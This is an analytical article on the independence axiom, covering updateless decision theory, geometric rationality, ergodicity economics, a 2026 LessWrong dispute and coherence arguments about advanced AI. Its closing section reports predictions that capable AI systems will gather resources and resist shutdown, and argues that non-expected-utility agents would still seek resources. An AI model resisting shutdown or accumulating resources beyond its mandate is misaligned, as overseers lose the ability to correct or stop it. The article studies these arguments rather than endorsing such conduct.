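The outer sum runs over observations and the inner sum over worlds. The agent can maximise each bracket separately, and an expected-utility maximiser that has updated on o by Bayes' rule maximises the bracket for o.

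The sum can split in this way only if value is a sum over worlds, which independence guarantees, and no payoff depends on what the agent would have done in another world. The Allais agent violates the first condition because it squares total probabilities. Counterfactual mugging violates the second because the payment on heads depends on what the agent does on tails. In both cases, an agent that chooses separably may wish it could bind its later self.

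An updateless agent that ranks whole policies can pay Omega without violating independence. It prefers $0 to losing $100, but prefers the policy of paying once heads is taken into account. Independence would rule out this reversal only if both options were mixed with the same third lottery, and here heads brings $10,000 under the policy of paying and nothing under the policy of refusing. Dai's theory maximised expected utility, although he described this as a temporary placeholder for uncertainty about mathematical facts.

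### Garrabrant's argument

In December 2022, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant took a more radical position in his answer to the question *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*. In his view, reflectively stable agents are updateless, so after an observation they still care about the worlds in which they would have observed something else. Every argument for utility that he knew of assumes that agents stop caring about those worlds. He concluded that people should have realised that "all of utility theory is wrong" when they discovered updatelessness.

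As an example of the mistake, Garrabrant quoted a defence of the axiom by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's staged choice, someone sees how a coin has landed and then considers only what remains, a 90 per cent chance of $5M and a 10 per cent chance of nothing. Hammond, Wakker and Gustafsson take the same step in their arguments when they have the agent ignore the 89 tickets that the draw has ruled out.

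Garrabrant's claim about stable agents depends on the presence of predictors or something similar, because in ordinary decision trees an expected-utility maximiser can update and still be stable. Another answer to the same question recommended expected-utility maximisers as a theoretical tool because they may be close to stable under self-modification.

Garrabrant later clarified that rational agents can have a utility function but do not need one. He suggested giving an updateless agent any complete ranking of lotteries, including one that violates independence. Each policy leads to a lottery, and the agent adopts the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. His theory of geometric rationality allows such rankings, and the updateless Allais agent is a simple example.

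### Does choosing a complete plan require independence?

Fallenstein (2012) argued in *Why you must maximize expected utility* that even an agent that chooses a complete plan should satisfy independence. Fallenstein imagined a genie, representing an idealised AI, that compares giant lookup tables, each specifying what to do in every possible situation. The genie's owner has to write a formula for picking the best table, and the axioms restrict which formulas are allowed.

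Fallenstein defends independence with a story about a bet. Omega invites someone to bet on a fair coin. A correct bet pays $10,000 on heads and $100 on tails, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3 per cent chance that Omega has been called away, in which case the player receives a book whichever bet they chose. If Omega is still there, heads is the better bet, and if Omega has left, the bet makes no difference. The player should therefore bet on heads without knowing whether Omega is there.

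Fallenstein compares this to a rule about evidence. If one possible result of an experiment would raise a hypothesis's probability and the other leave it unchanged, a Bayesian should already consider the hypothesis more likely. Similarly, if one result would make an action more attractive and the other no less attractive, the agent should already find it more attractive.

The analogy does not hold for the Allais agent. Before learning anything about the ticket, the agent prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Yet it would prefer Gamble 2 if it learned that the ticket was one of the first 11, and would be indifferent if it learned that the ticket was above 11. Its probabilities still obey the rule about evidence, because a probability is always the weighted average of what it could be after the result. Values average in the same way only if they are linear in probability, which independence was supposed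 to establish.

*On The Independence Axiom* accepts that independence is almost trivial for the genie, but objects that real agents live in time and cannot view every possible history from outside. This concedes too much about the genie, because choosing everything at once does not force it to value lotteries linearly. A genie with the Allais agent's formula can compare the same tables, compute the value of each resulting lottery and pick the best.

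Fallenstein is more persuasive about cases like Machina's mother, in which a parent would rather toss a coin than decide which of two children gets a car. If only the probabilities mattered, the parent would be just as happy to let the children's eccentric old kindergarten teacher decide, as long as each child seemed to have an even chance. Most parents would not be, so they must care about how the decision is made, which can be part of the outcome. Fallenstein adds that a 50 per cent probability describes what the parent believes, not a feature of the world that anyone could try to bring about. This explains the parent's choice, but the Allais agent need not treat a probability as a goal. It can care only about prizes and still weigh their probabilities non-linearly when comparing risks.

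### A violation that never shows

Fallenstein also asked why it matters what an agent would do in choices it never faces. Nesov later raised this as a problem for coherence arguments. An updateless agent makes a single choice between policies, so it has no other choices that this one could be consistent with. Independence relates at least two choices, so an agent that only ever makes one cannot reveal a violation.

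For the Allais agent, the result is exact. Suppose that its best policy gives it a chance a of at least $1M and a chance b of $5M. An expected-utility maximiser with utilities of 0 for nothing, a for $1M and a + b for $5M would choose a policy with the same chances. To see why, let some other policy have chances c and d. That policy has an expected utility of ac + bd, and

ac + bd = ½ · [(a² + b²) + (c² + d²) − (a − c)² − (b − d)²].

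The Allais agent ranks its own policy highest, so c² + d² is at most a² + b². The right-hand side is therefore at most a² + b², the expected utility of the best policy, and equals it only if c = a and d = b.

In Raiffa's tree, for example, a coin toss determines which pair of Allais gambles the agent faces. Without fees, the Allais agent's best plan is Gamble 1 after heads and Gamble 3 after tails, which gives a = 0.555 and b = 0. An expected-utility maximiser that cares only about winning at least $1M would choose the same plan. The Allais pattern disappears because the agent now makes a single choice covering both pairs.

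In ordinary trees, an Allais agent that could rewrite itself once, at the start, could therefore become an updating expected-utility maximiser without losing anything. But its new utilities would depend on which policies were available, so they would not measure how much the agent values the prizes in general. The result also doesn't extend to every agent that violates independence. An agent that takes square roots instead of squares can strictly prefer a mixture to both of its components, which no expected-utility maximiser would do.

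### Four agents

An agent may update or not, and either kind may satisfy or violate independence, which gives four kinds of agent. In the table, the updating agents choose separably and plan ahead, and the updateless agents know which problems they may face.

| Agent | Exploitable in ordinary trees? | Stable in ordinary trees? | Stable when predictors are present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating, obeys independence | No | Yes | No, it would make itself pay Omega |
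| Updating, violates independence | Yes, it pays in the upfront pump | No | No |
| Updateless, obeys independence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Updateless, violates independence | No | Yes | Yes |

Both updateless agents are stable because they already follow the policy they rank highest, and rewriting themselves could only lead them to another policy they could have chosen anyway. The proof that such an agent never follows a dominated plan also covers problems with predictors, because it only compares what two policies give in each state. If the Allais agent values money linearly, it values the policy of paying Omega at −100 + (1/2)² × 10,100 = $2,425. It is just as stable as the expected-utility maximiser but more cautious, since it pays only if the prize is above $300, while the maximiser pays if the prize is above $100.

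The table leaves out predictors that reward or punish an agent for its decision rule, regardless of what the agent does. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented a being that kills the family of anyone who isn't an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist". Any other agent that expected to meet this being would want to rewrite itself as one, so no agent is stable in every conceivable problem.

When predictors are present, an agent's reflective stability depends on whether it updates, not on whether it obeys the independence axiom. Stability is therefore a reason not to always choose separably, but it does not settle whether to accept independence. In ordinary decision trees, stability is a reason to accept independence only for agents that choose separably.

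Defenders of the axiom can weaken separability so that an agent should ignore unrealised possibilities unless its choice affects what it would have received in them. This allows the agent to pay Omega but still requires the Allais agent to swap its million for B after the draw, because swapping does not change what the other 89 tickets would have paid. Together with dynamic consistency and reduction, the weaker principle still implies independence, since Hammond's proof uses only trees without predictors.

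One reader raised a similar objection with Garrabrant, asking what predictors had to do with Yudkowsky's coin. Garrabrant agreed that they had no direct bearing on it, but said that dropping unrealised worlds is a mistake in other problems, so people should be open to agents that refuse to do it here too. His point gives us reason to ask for an argument for the weaker principle, but it does not refute the principle. That argument cannot appeal to stability, because the Allais agent would rewrite itself so as not to follow the principle.

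One can also deny that instability is a fault. DiGiovanni, in *against dynamic consistency*, doubts that rationality requires either dynamic consistency or updatelessness. He builds on Hedden's view, which resembles the picture Buchak considered of an agent as a series of momentary selves. If he is right, an updating expected-utility maximiser who refuses Omega makes no mistake, and neither does the sophisticated Allais agent who pays to avoid a later offer.

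### When the policy starts

An updateless agent has to choose its policy from some point in time, and stability does not determine which. Suppose an updating agent first considers rewriting itself at noon. It will make itself pay in any mugging whose coin has not yet landed. But if a coin landed tails at eleven, rewriting itself cannot earn it anything from that game, so it keeps the $100. A commenter on Dai's post likewise recommended keeping the money and becoming trustworthy afterwards if similar encounters are likely enough. The agent is stable from noon onwards, but it would also have been stable from eleven or from birth if it had rewritten itself then.

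The agent pays in Nesov's game only if it judges its policy from its position before the toss, when it had not yet heard of the game. It could ask what it would have committed to when it came into existence, if it had been able to think of everything. Or it could use a prior from before it had observed anything. An earlier starting point covers more possible bargains, but it makes the agent rely on beliefs it formed when it knew less.

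Critics illustrated the problem with No-mega, a being that pays $10,000 to those who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. One critic argued that the agent has no good prior to use. A prior from before it knew which being it would meet ignores what it has learned since, but if the agent uses everything it now knows, the coin has landed tails and paying only loses money.

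Defenders replied that the agent can resolve to pay only when Omega appears. No-mega then matters only to the extent that it is likely to be watching, and an opposite being that rewards people for paying is about equally likely, so the two roughly cancel out. This reply depends on a reasonable prior. An agent that has a bad prior and never updates could keep paying for bargains with beings that do not exist. Some later proposals therefore let an agent be updateless for a time but require it to eventually act on any particular fact it has learned.

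If an agent violates independence, its choices depend on the starting point from which it chooses its policy, even without predictors. Suppose the Allais agent chooses a policy for its whole life, and its best policy gives it a 60 per cent chance of at least $1M and a 20 per cent chance of $5M. In any Allais problem it might later face, it acts as if $0, $1M and $5M had utilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.8, and chooses Gambles 2 and 4. If the chance of $5M is 5 per cent instead, the utilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.65, and it chooses Gambles 1 and 3. If it waits until it knows which pair it faces and considers nothing else, it chooses Gambles 1 and 4. An expected-utility maximiser makes the same choices in ordinary decision trees from any starting point, so it has to settle on one only if it expects to deal with predictors.

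## Geometric rationality, ergodicity economics and the dispute of 2026

An agent that gives up independence still needs another way to rank lotteries. Garrabrant proposed one, geometric rationality, in 2022, the same year he argued that updateless agents do not need a utility function. The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators developed a second approach, ergodicity economics, in which an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. In March 2026, Ihor Kendiukhov argued in an essay that ergodicity economics and updateless decision theory both show that the axiom is dispensable. Geometric rationality violates independence, but ergodicity economics probably does not, which weakens the essay's main example.

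### One agent with several utility functions

Garrabrant's definition gives an agent several utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1, and a weight for each function. The weights add up to 1. To value a lottery, the agent finds its expected utility under each function and takes the weighted geometric mean of the results:

V(X) = EU₁(X)^w₁ × EU₂(X)^w₂ × … × EUₙ(X)^wₙ.

With two functions and equal weights, this is the square root of the product. With one function, it is ordinary expected utility, so expected-utility maximisers are a special case.

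His example is a married couple, whom he treats as one agent. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, where he would much rather live than in either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They will take the offer if it comes. Otherwise they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in the cases where they go to California.

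For example, suppose Alice's utilities are 1 for Atlanta and 0.2 for both Boston and California, and Bob's are 0.1 for Atlanta, 0.6 for Boston and 1 for California.

| Lottery | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Value to the couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.316 |
| Boston | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.346 |
| Coin toss between Atlanta and Boston | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.458 |
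| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.543 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.429 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but reverses this preference when each is mixed with California, which violates independence. It also prefers the coin toss to either city, because a product is low when one of its factors is low, and the toss gives both people a reasonable expectation. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a mixture to both of its parts.

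Garrabrant rejects the axiom because the couple cares about fairness, and whether an arrangement is fair depends partly on what would have happened in other possible worlds. He thinks one person can reasonably treat their own different kinds of preference the same way.

### Whether the couple is safe

Suppose Bob does not get the job, and someone offers to let the couple move to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. A couple that now ignored California would pay. Garrabrant's couple is updateless, so they still count the worlds in which Bob got the job, and they refuse. Garrabrant extends this to a couple that had never considered what to do if Bob did not get the job. They work out what they would have planned had they thought about it earlier, and follow that plan. The coin toss also requires them to be updateless. If they only looked ahead after the coin came up Atlanta, they would want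 to toss again, as Machina's mother would if she chose separably.

The earlier proof that an agent following its best plan never follows a dominated one does not apply to this couple, because the couple does not respect dominance. It ranks Boston above Atlanta, so moving to Boston for certain gives it a better chance of the better city than the toss does, yet it prefers the toss. Suppose tossing the coin lowers Alice's and Bob's utilities by 0.05 each. The toss is then worth √(0.55 × 0.30), about 0.406, which is still more than Boston. Whichever city the coin picks, the couple would rank moving to Boston without the toss higher, so by its own ranking of outcomes it has followed a dominated plan.

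A weaker guarantee still holds. If the couple carries out its best plan, no other available plan would have given both Alice and Bob a better outcome in every state, because the couple's value rises whenever both expected utilities rise. The costly toss is consistent with this guarantee, since Alice is better off in Atlanta than she would have been in Boston. The guarantee seems to be enough for two people who share a decision, but it is less clear that it is enough for one person with mixed motives, who could have had an outcome they themselves rank higher in every state.

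The formula also needs more information than preferences over lotteries provide. If we halve Bob's utilities and add 0.5, Atlanta gets 0.55, Boston 0.8 and California 1. Bob would still make all the same choices on his own, but the couple now values Atlanta at 0.742 and Boston at 0.4, so it switches to preferring Atlanta. Someone using the formula therefore has to decide what counts as zero utility for each person.

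### A bet with a growing average and a shrinking typical result

The standard example in ergodicity economics is a repeated bet on a fair coin. Heads increases the agent's wealth by 50 per cent, and tails reduces it by 40 per cent. The mean grows by 5 per cent a round, since

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05.

But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Wealth on a path with equal numbers of heads and tails therefore shrinks by an average of about 5 per cent per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). An agent that starts with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36 after two rounds, with equal probability. The mean is $110.25, but three of the four paths lose money. After 100 rounds, the mean is about $13,150 and the median is 52 cents. The agent has about a 14 per cent chance of being ahead, and the few paths with very many heads account for the high mean.

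In Peters's usage, a quantity is ergodic if its average along one path over a long time equals its average over many parallel copies at one moment. Wealth in this bet is not ergodic. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) argues that expectation values are meaningful only when there are many copies or the quantity is ergodic, whereas a person lives through one path. It proposes averaging the growth of wealth over time instead. This requires no utility function, but the agent has to know how its wealth changes from round to round.

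The first step of the method is to look for a function v of wealth, called the ergodic mapping, whose change during a round does not depend on how rich the agent already is. The agent then picks the option with the highest average change in v.

- If wealth changes by fixed sums, such as winning $50 or losing $40 whatever one owns, v is wealth itself. These are additive dynamics. The average change is +$5, so the agent accepts the bet.
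- If wealth changes by fixed percentages, v is the logarithm of wealth. These are multiplicative dynamics. In the coin bet, the average change is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, about −0.053, so the agent refuses.

Other dynamics have other mappings. If the square root of wealth moved by steps of fixed size, v would be the square root.

If the agent can choose what fraction of its wealth to stake on the percentage bet, the method is to stake a quarter each time. This rule is called the Kelly criterion. The agent then gains 12.5 per cent or loses 10 per cent of its wealth each round, and its median wealth after 100 rounds is about $186. It has a 96 per cent chance of finishing richer than someone who stakes everything in every round, although staking everything gives a higher mean wealth.

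### What economists made of it

Much of this fits within expected utility theory. For fixed dynamics, the agent maximises the expected change in a fixed function of wealth, v. It is therefore an expected-utility maximiser with utility function v, and it obeys independence. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* (2021), an economist's response to Peters's 2019 paper in *Nature Physics*, accepts that his approach may determine how curved the utility function is but denies that it replaces the theory. In the forum discussion *exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, a critic described most defences of the approach as arguments against "risk neutral utility", which means valuing money linearly. Expected utility theory does not require this, and an agent with logarithmic utility refuses to stake all its wealth on the coin bet.

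*Ergodicity in Economics*, a decision-theoretic evaluation of a compound lottery that Peters discussed, finds that the apparent paradox depends on a utility function with no upper limit. The coin bet shows why. An expected-utility maximiser with wealth x accepts the bet only if

u(1.5x) − u(x) ≥ u(x) − u(0.6x).

If an agent accepts the gamble at every level of wealth, each further 50 per cent increase must be worth at least as much to it as the last one, so its utility grows without limit. An agent with bounded utility must therefore start refusing at some level of wealth. Decision theorists already knew that unbounded utility leads to strange results.

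In 2023, Matthew Ford and John Kay raised a different objection in *Econ Journal Watch*. They argued that ergodicity economics avoids the central problem of choice under uncertainty because it applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains. In the coin bet, for instance, the growth rate along a single path approaches −5 per cent as the number of rounds increases. The limit is certain, so an agent that compares limiting growth rates does not have to weigh possible results against each other.

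Peters and ten colleagues responded in the same issue with *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen et al., 2023). They agreed that the criticism would be justified if the theory worked only in such conditions, but said that Ford and Kay had misunderstood the theory. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay replied that the eleven had misread their paper and left their criticism unanswered. Ford has also objected elsewhere that work in this field often presents expected utility as if it applied only to static problems. This objection is clearly correct, since one can treat 100 rounds of betting as a single lottery over final wealth.

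The first objection matters most when the number of rounds is small. Suppose someone has $1, no other way to earn money, and an urgent need for something that costs $2. Two rounds of the coin bet give them a 1/4 chance of having $2.25, while refusing leaves them with no chance of reaching $2. The long-run growth rate is the same negative number as before, but they can't decide from that alone. They also need to know how much they value each amount of money, which is the information a utility function was meant to provide.

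### Kendiukhov's essay

Kendiukhov (2026) put the theory to a new use in *On Independence Axiom*, an essay he published on LessWrong on 8 March 2026 and which is now titled *On The Independence Axiom*. He compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians spent centuries trying to derive from the other postulates. In the nineteenth century, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky assumed it was false and found a consistent geometry. Kendiukhov proposes doing the same with independence in decision theory.

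Kendiukhov's argument starts from Hammond's theorem and the fact that an agent that violates independence can avoid exploitation by giving up separability, as the updateless Allais agent does. His own example, however, is an agent that maximises the growth of its wealth. He regards it as a resolute chooser because it evaluates the whole series of bets and then carries out its strategy. He also claims that it violates independence because its effective utility function changes with the dynamics.

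### Does a growth maximiser violate independence?

One reader replied that an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would make the same choices as a growth maximiser. Kendiukhov agreed for multiplicative dynamics, but said that the two differ under additive dynamics, where the growth maximiser values money linearly and the log-utility agent remains cautious.

The reader answered that the difference is small when the stakes are small. With $10,000, an agent with logarithmic utility values a bet that wins $50 or loses $40 at about $4.90, while an agent that values money linearly values it at $5. With $100, the logarithmic agent refuses the bet and the linear agent accepts it. But accepting looks like the mistake here, because two losses would leave the agent with $20 and a third would put it in debt, which is a strange result for a theory about surviving along a single path.

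The $100 case also shows what is wrong with the claim about independence. For this agent, one round of either the additive or the multiplicative bet is the same lottery, an even chance of $150 or $60. It accepts one and refuses the other because it expects different bets afterwards. If those later bets will take place, the two choices lead to different lotteries over final wealth, and an expected-utility maximiser could also treat them differently. If they will not, the agent has ranked the same lottery in two ways, so it has no single ranking of lotteries over wealth to which the axiom could apply.

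Kendiukhov tried to construct a direct violation of independence using two compound lotteries that share a component C. He argued that if C follows multiplicative dynamics, the whole process is multiplicative, so the agent uses the logarithm and may prefer option A on the other branch. If C is additive, the agent uses a linear function and may prefer B. But a process that is multiplicative on one branch and additive on another is neither multiplicative nor additive as a whole. The only function whose changes are independent of wealth under both kinds of dynamics is a constant one, which would rank all options equally.

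Another critic concluded from this that the theory violates completeness. One example compares an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1 with a bet that has a 99 per cent chance of multiplying one's wealth by 100 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 0.0001 per cent of it. The second is obviously better for most people, but the theory measures the first in dollars per round and the second as a rate of growth. One reply was to use a different mapping for each bet, but that causes the problem, because each mapping gives an answer in its own units. Converting dollars into growth at the agent's current wealth would solve it, but amounts to using logarithmic utility for both bets.

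The theory therefore more plausibly violates completeness, at least until its supporters add a rule for mixed cases. A third reader suggested continuity instead. They described an agent that cares only about the distant future and gives absolute priority to one kind of growth over another, much like the agents that Hammond's continuity condition excludes. None of these readings makes a growth maximiser a clear example of an agent violating independence.

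### Sticking to a plan

Another objection was that sticking to a plan does not distinguish agents that violate independence from agents that obey it, because any dynamically consistent agent sticks to its plan. To show that a growth maximiser gives up separability, Kendiukhov would need a case in which the agent keeps to its plan even though it would deviate if it reconsidered using only what can still happen. Someone else in the discussion asked him whether the agent lacks dynamic consistency or separability.

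In the coin bet, an agent that re-evaluates after every toss makes the same choices as one that fixed its strategy at the start. The logarithm of final wealth is a sum with one term for each round, so the best stake in the next round is a quarter of current wealth, whatever happened earlier.

Thornley had cited Gustafsson's objection that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or change them. Kendiukhov replied that a growth maximiser does neither, because at every point it wants to carry out the strategy that is best for the whole trajectory. That is true, but the same is true of an expected-utility maximiser. The objection concerns agents whose later preferences conflict with their plan, and the example doesn't show how such agents could handle the conflict. The updateless Allais agent, which keeps its million after the draw, is a better example for Kendiukhov.

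After Thornley corrected him about sophisticated choosers, Kendiukhov added a note that only resolute choosers are immune to money pumps. A commenter then tried to show that a sophisticated chooser would pay again and again. In the example, a driver will rescue someone from the desert only if he predicts that they will pay him $100 in the city. The person values their life at $1M but knows they would not pay once safe. They therefore give a third party $999,999 for a promise of $100.01 if they pay the driver. The third party then promises them two cents for not paying the driver, at no charge, which removes the incentive, and charges another $999,999 to add two cents to the reward for paying him.

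Another reader pointed out that the victim pays repeatedly only because each new offer is a surprise, and that an expected-utility maximiser who kept betting against the next offer would also lose. The commenter conceded this, but Kendiukhov still accepted the story as a stronger result and promised to update his note. His first correction was enough, since a standard money pump requires the agent to know in advance which offers it will face.

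### The Allais and Ellsberg patterns

Kendiukhov also argues in the essay that both classic patterns are rational, and explains the Allais pattern by the agent's total exposure to risk. If the shared component of two lotteries is a large sum, it acts as a safety net, so the agent can take more risk with the rest, but if the shared component is nothing, the agent should be careful.

As a critic noted, this predicts the opposite of what Allais's respondents do. They choose the safe option when the shared 89 per cent pays $1M and the risky option when it pays nothing. Kendiukhov illustrated his reasoning with lotteries that give a 90 per cent chance of the shared component and a 10 per cent chance of a bet that doubles or halves the agent's wealth. Another reader observed that the risk of losing half is 5 per cent whatever the shared component is. The shared component pays out only when the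 bet does not take place, so it cannot offset a loss from the bet.

For the Ellsberg urn, Kendiukhov considers an agent that stakes a fraction f of its wealth at even odds on a colour with probability p. The long-run growth rate is

g(p) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

For a fixed stake, g is a straight line in p, so its average over the possible compositions of the urn equals its value at the average composition. He says that g is concave in p and that the average is therefore lower, which would give the agent a reason to prefer known odds. But suppose the agent stakes 20 per cent of its wealth. If p is known to be 1/2, the growth rate is −0.020. If p is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, the rates are −0.122 and 0.081, and their average is also −0.020.

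His other argument is that an agent can choose the best stake only if it knows the probability. This is true, but it is no reason to prefer a bet known to be even, because the best stake on that bet is zero. If someone draws repeatedly from the unknown urn and replaces the ball each time, the agent can learn which colour is more common. If that colour has probability 3/4, the agent can stake half its wealth on it each round, and its wealth on a typical path grows by about 14 per cent a round. The agent should therefore prefer the unknown urn in a long series of bets.

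Kendiukhov does not discuss how someone might exploit an agent with Ellsberg's preferences. Two months before his essay, Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argued that such agents are open to money pumps under general conditions. Unlike earlier arguments based on backward induction, theirs does not assume that a rational agent expects to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. But the conditions cannot include every agent with Ellsberg's preferences. An agent that chooses the whole plan with the best worst case and carries it out is safe, because a plan that does better in every state also has a better worst case.

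### Long runs and competition

Kendiukhov also addressed a 2009 LessWrong argument by Stuart Armstrong about agents without the independence axiom. Armstrong showed that if such an agent faces many unrelated lotteries with limited spread, and does not actively seek risk, the total becomes so predictable that only the means matter. The agent then behaves much like an expected-utility maximiser. Kendiukhov objected that this works for gains that add up, whereas wealth often compounds. But taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so Armstrong's reasoning can be applied to the logarithm of wealth. The agent would then behave much like an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility.

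In the discussion of the essay, Steven Byrnes asked whether AI systems that follow the axiom would gradually gain more resources than others in a free market. One reply was that this depends on how one measures success, because agents that maximise expected resources will do best by that measure. In the coin bet, agents that stake everything have the highest average wealth after 100 rounds, but agents that stake a quarter are usually richer. Both kinds maximise the expectation of some function of wealth, so competition between them cannot show whether violating independence is an advantage.

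### Two separate questions

The essay's broadest claim is that separate lines of research have converged on dropping the axiom. Kendiukhov counts rank-dependent utility and prospect theory among them. Thornley objected that these theories were mainly meant to describe how people behave, and Kendiukhov answered that the shared pattern matters more than each theory's purpose. But anyone describing violations of independence has to use a theory that permits them, so this agreement provides little evidence about what is rational.

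Kendiukhov gives more weight to the agreement between ergodicity economics and updateless decision theory, and suggests that the most reflectively stable agents may be those that violate the independence axiom. A sceptical reader replied that an updateless agent can obey independence when it chooses its policy. Kendiukhov later separated two questions to clear up confusion in the comments. The first is how to value a probability distribution over outcomes, which is what the dispute about independence concerns. The second is how to work out which distribution an action leads to, and he placed updateless decision theory under this question. He called the two questions orthogonal and said that any answer to one can go with any answer to the other. If so, updateless decision theory supports neither side of the dispute.

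## What remains of the utility-function picture of agents

Much writing about advanced AI assumes that capable systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers. The usual argument is that any other agent will sometimes throw away things it wants, and that a capable system would not do this. Many authors go on to predict that such systems will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being shut down.

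The exploitability argument for independence has a gap, because an agent that ranks whole plans and carries out the best one can violate the axiom without following a dominated plan. But such an agent might still look like a utility maximiser to an observer.

### The coherence argument

The best-known version of the argument in writing on AI is Yudkowsky's (2017) *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. His case for independence uses the common ratio effect, in which someone prefers $1M for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5M, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5M to a 50 per cent chance of $1M. In his example, a coin is tossed, and this person gets nothing if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a switch determines whether they get $1M for certain or the 90 per cent chance of $5M. The switch starts at the certain $1M.

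Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch, because they prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5M to a 50 per cent chance of $1M. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back. They end up one penny poorer after heads and two after tails, and would have done better to leave the switch alone.

Like the earlier two-payment pump, this one works only on a naive chooser. Yudkowsky nevertheless concludes that anyone whose choices do not fit expected utility must be using a dominated strategy. In a footnote, he admits that his examples are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" rather than proofs.

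In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage show that agents satisfying certain axioms maximise expected utility, but they are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that some agents accept bets that lose money overall, but these arguments restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Money-pump arguments concern preferences, but depend on disputable assumptions about how agents choose over time. Thornley mainly criticised the case for the completeness axiom. He added that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms, including independence, assume complete preferences.

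One critic replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that a plain-English summary need not list them all. The two agreed that Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is the kind of theorem Yudkowsky wanted, for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Yudkowsky also regards it as the real argument.

Wald's theorem starts from a table of the utility each policy yields in each state of the world. In the finite case, a policy is undominated if no other policy, or random mixture of policies, does at least as well in every state and better in some. The theorem is that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

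Wald's theorem does not establish independence, because it restricts what an agent does within one problem, while independence relates its choices across problems. The Allais agent, which chooses Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, shows the difference. With Savage's 100 tickets and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, an expected-utility maximiser would make the first choice if it thought ticket 1 more likely than tickets 2 to 11 together, and the second if it thought ticket 1 less likely. Neither choice is dominated, so by the theorem each maximises expected utility under some set of probabilities, but no single set fits both.

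### Fitting a utility function afterwards

Whether a safe violator still looks like a utility maximiser depends on how freely the observer may choose the utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. A function fitted this way does not predict anything about what the agent will do next.

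The Allais agent's best policy in any ordinary decision tree also maximises expected utility for some assignment of utilities to the three prizes, but the assignment changes from tree to tree. An Allais agent that follows its plans keeps a sure million after the draw, but takes lottery B when someone offers it the same choice with no draw beforehand. An observer who records only the prizes cannot explain both choices with one utility function.

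The predictions about AI may hold up better than the theory behind them, because violating independence can make an agent more cautious without making it less goal-directed. The Allais agent respects dominance, so it prefers better chances of better outcomes and has much the same reason as an expected-utility maximiser to gather resources that improve those chances. But it would stake everything on doubling its utility only if the chance of success were above about 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for an expected-utility maximiser.

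### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of the axiom can also describe the outcomes more fully. Thornley suggested that someone who wins nothing may feel extra disappointment if the chance of winning nothing was only 1 per cent. If that feeling is part of the outcome, a person who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 to avoid it does not violate independence.

No rule of the theory forbids counting disappointment as part of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes how decision theory began with sums of money and later admitted outcomes such as being stuck in the rain without an umbrella. If an outcome can include getting wet, it should also be able to include disappointment.

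*On The Independence Axiom* argues that the axiom becomes unfalsifiable if outcomes can include any feature of the situation. One can then always redescribe the outcomes so that a choice fits the axiom, so the axiom cannot show that any choice is irrational. If outcomes are only sums of money or lives saved, the axiom does restrict choices, but many people violate it.

There is some middle ground, because a particular redescription can be wrong. Suppose winning nothing always hurts by the same amount when the person has given up a sure million. With utilities of 1 and 2 for $1M and $5M, and d for this painful version of nothing, the person prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 only if

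0.01 · d + 0.89 · 1 + 0.10 · 2 < 1,

so d must be below −9. The disappointment would have to be more than nine times as bad as $1M is good. If $5M is worth only 1.3, d need only be below −2, which is easier to believe. In both cases, the same person must also turn down B in favour of a sure million, since B involves the same disappointment. The Allais agent takes B, so this explanation does not fit its behaviour.

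A defender could reply that the disappointment is greater when the chance of winning nothing was smaller, as Thornley's wording suggests. This would explain why someone accepts B but refuses Gamble 2. But each adjustment like this makes it harder to find a choice that would count against the explanation.

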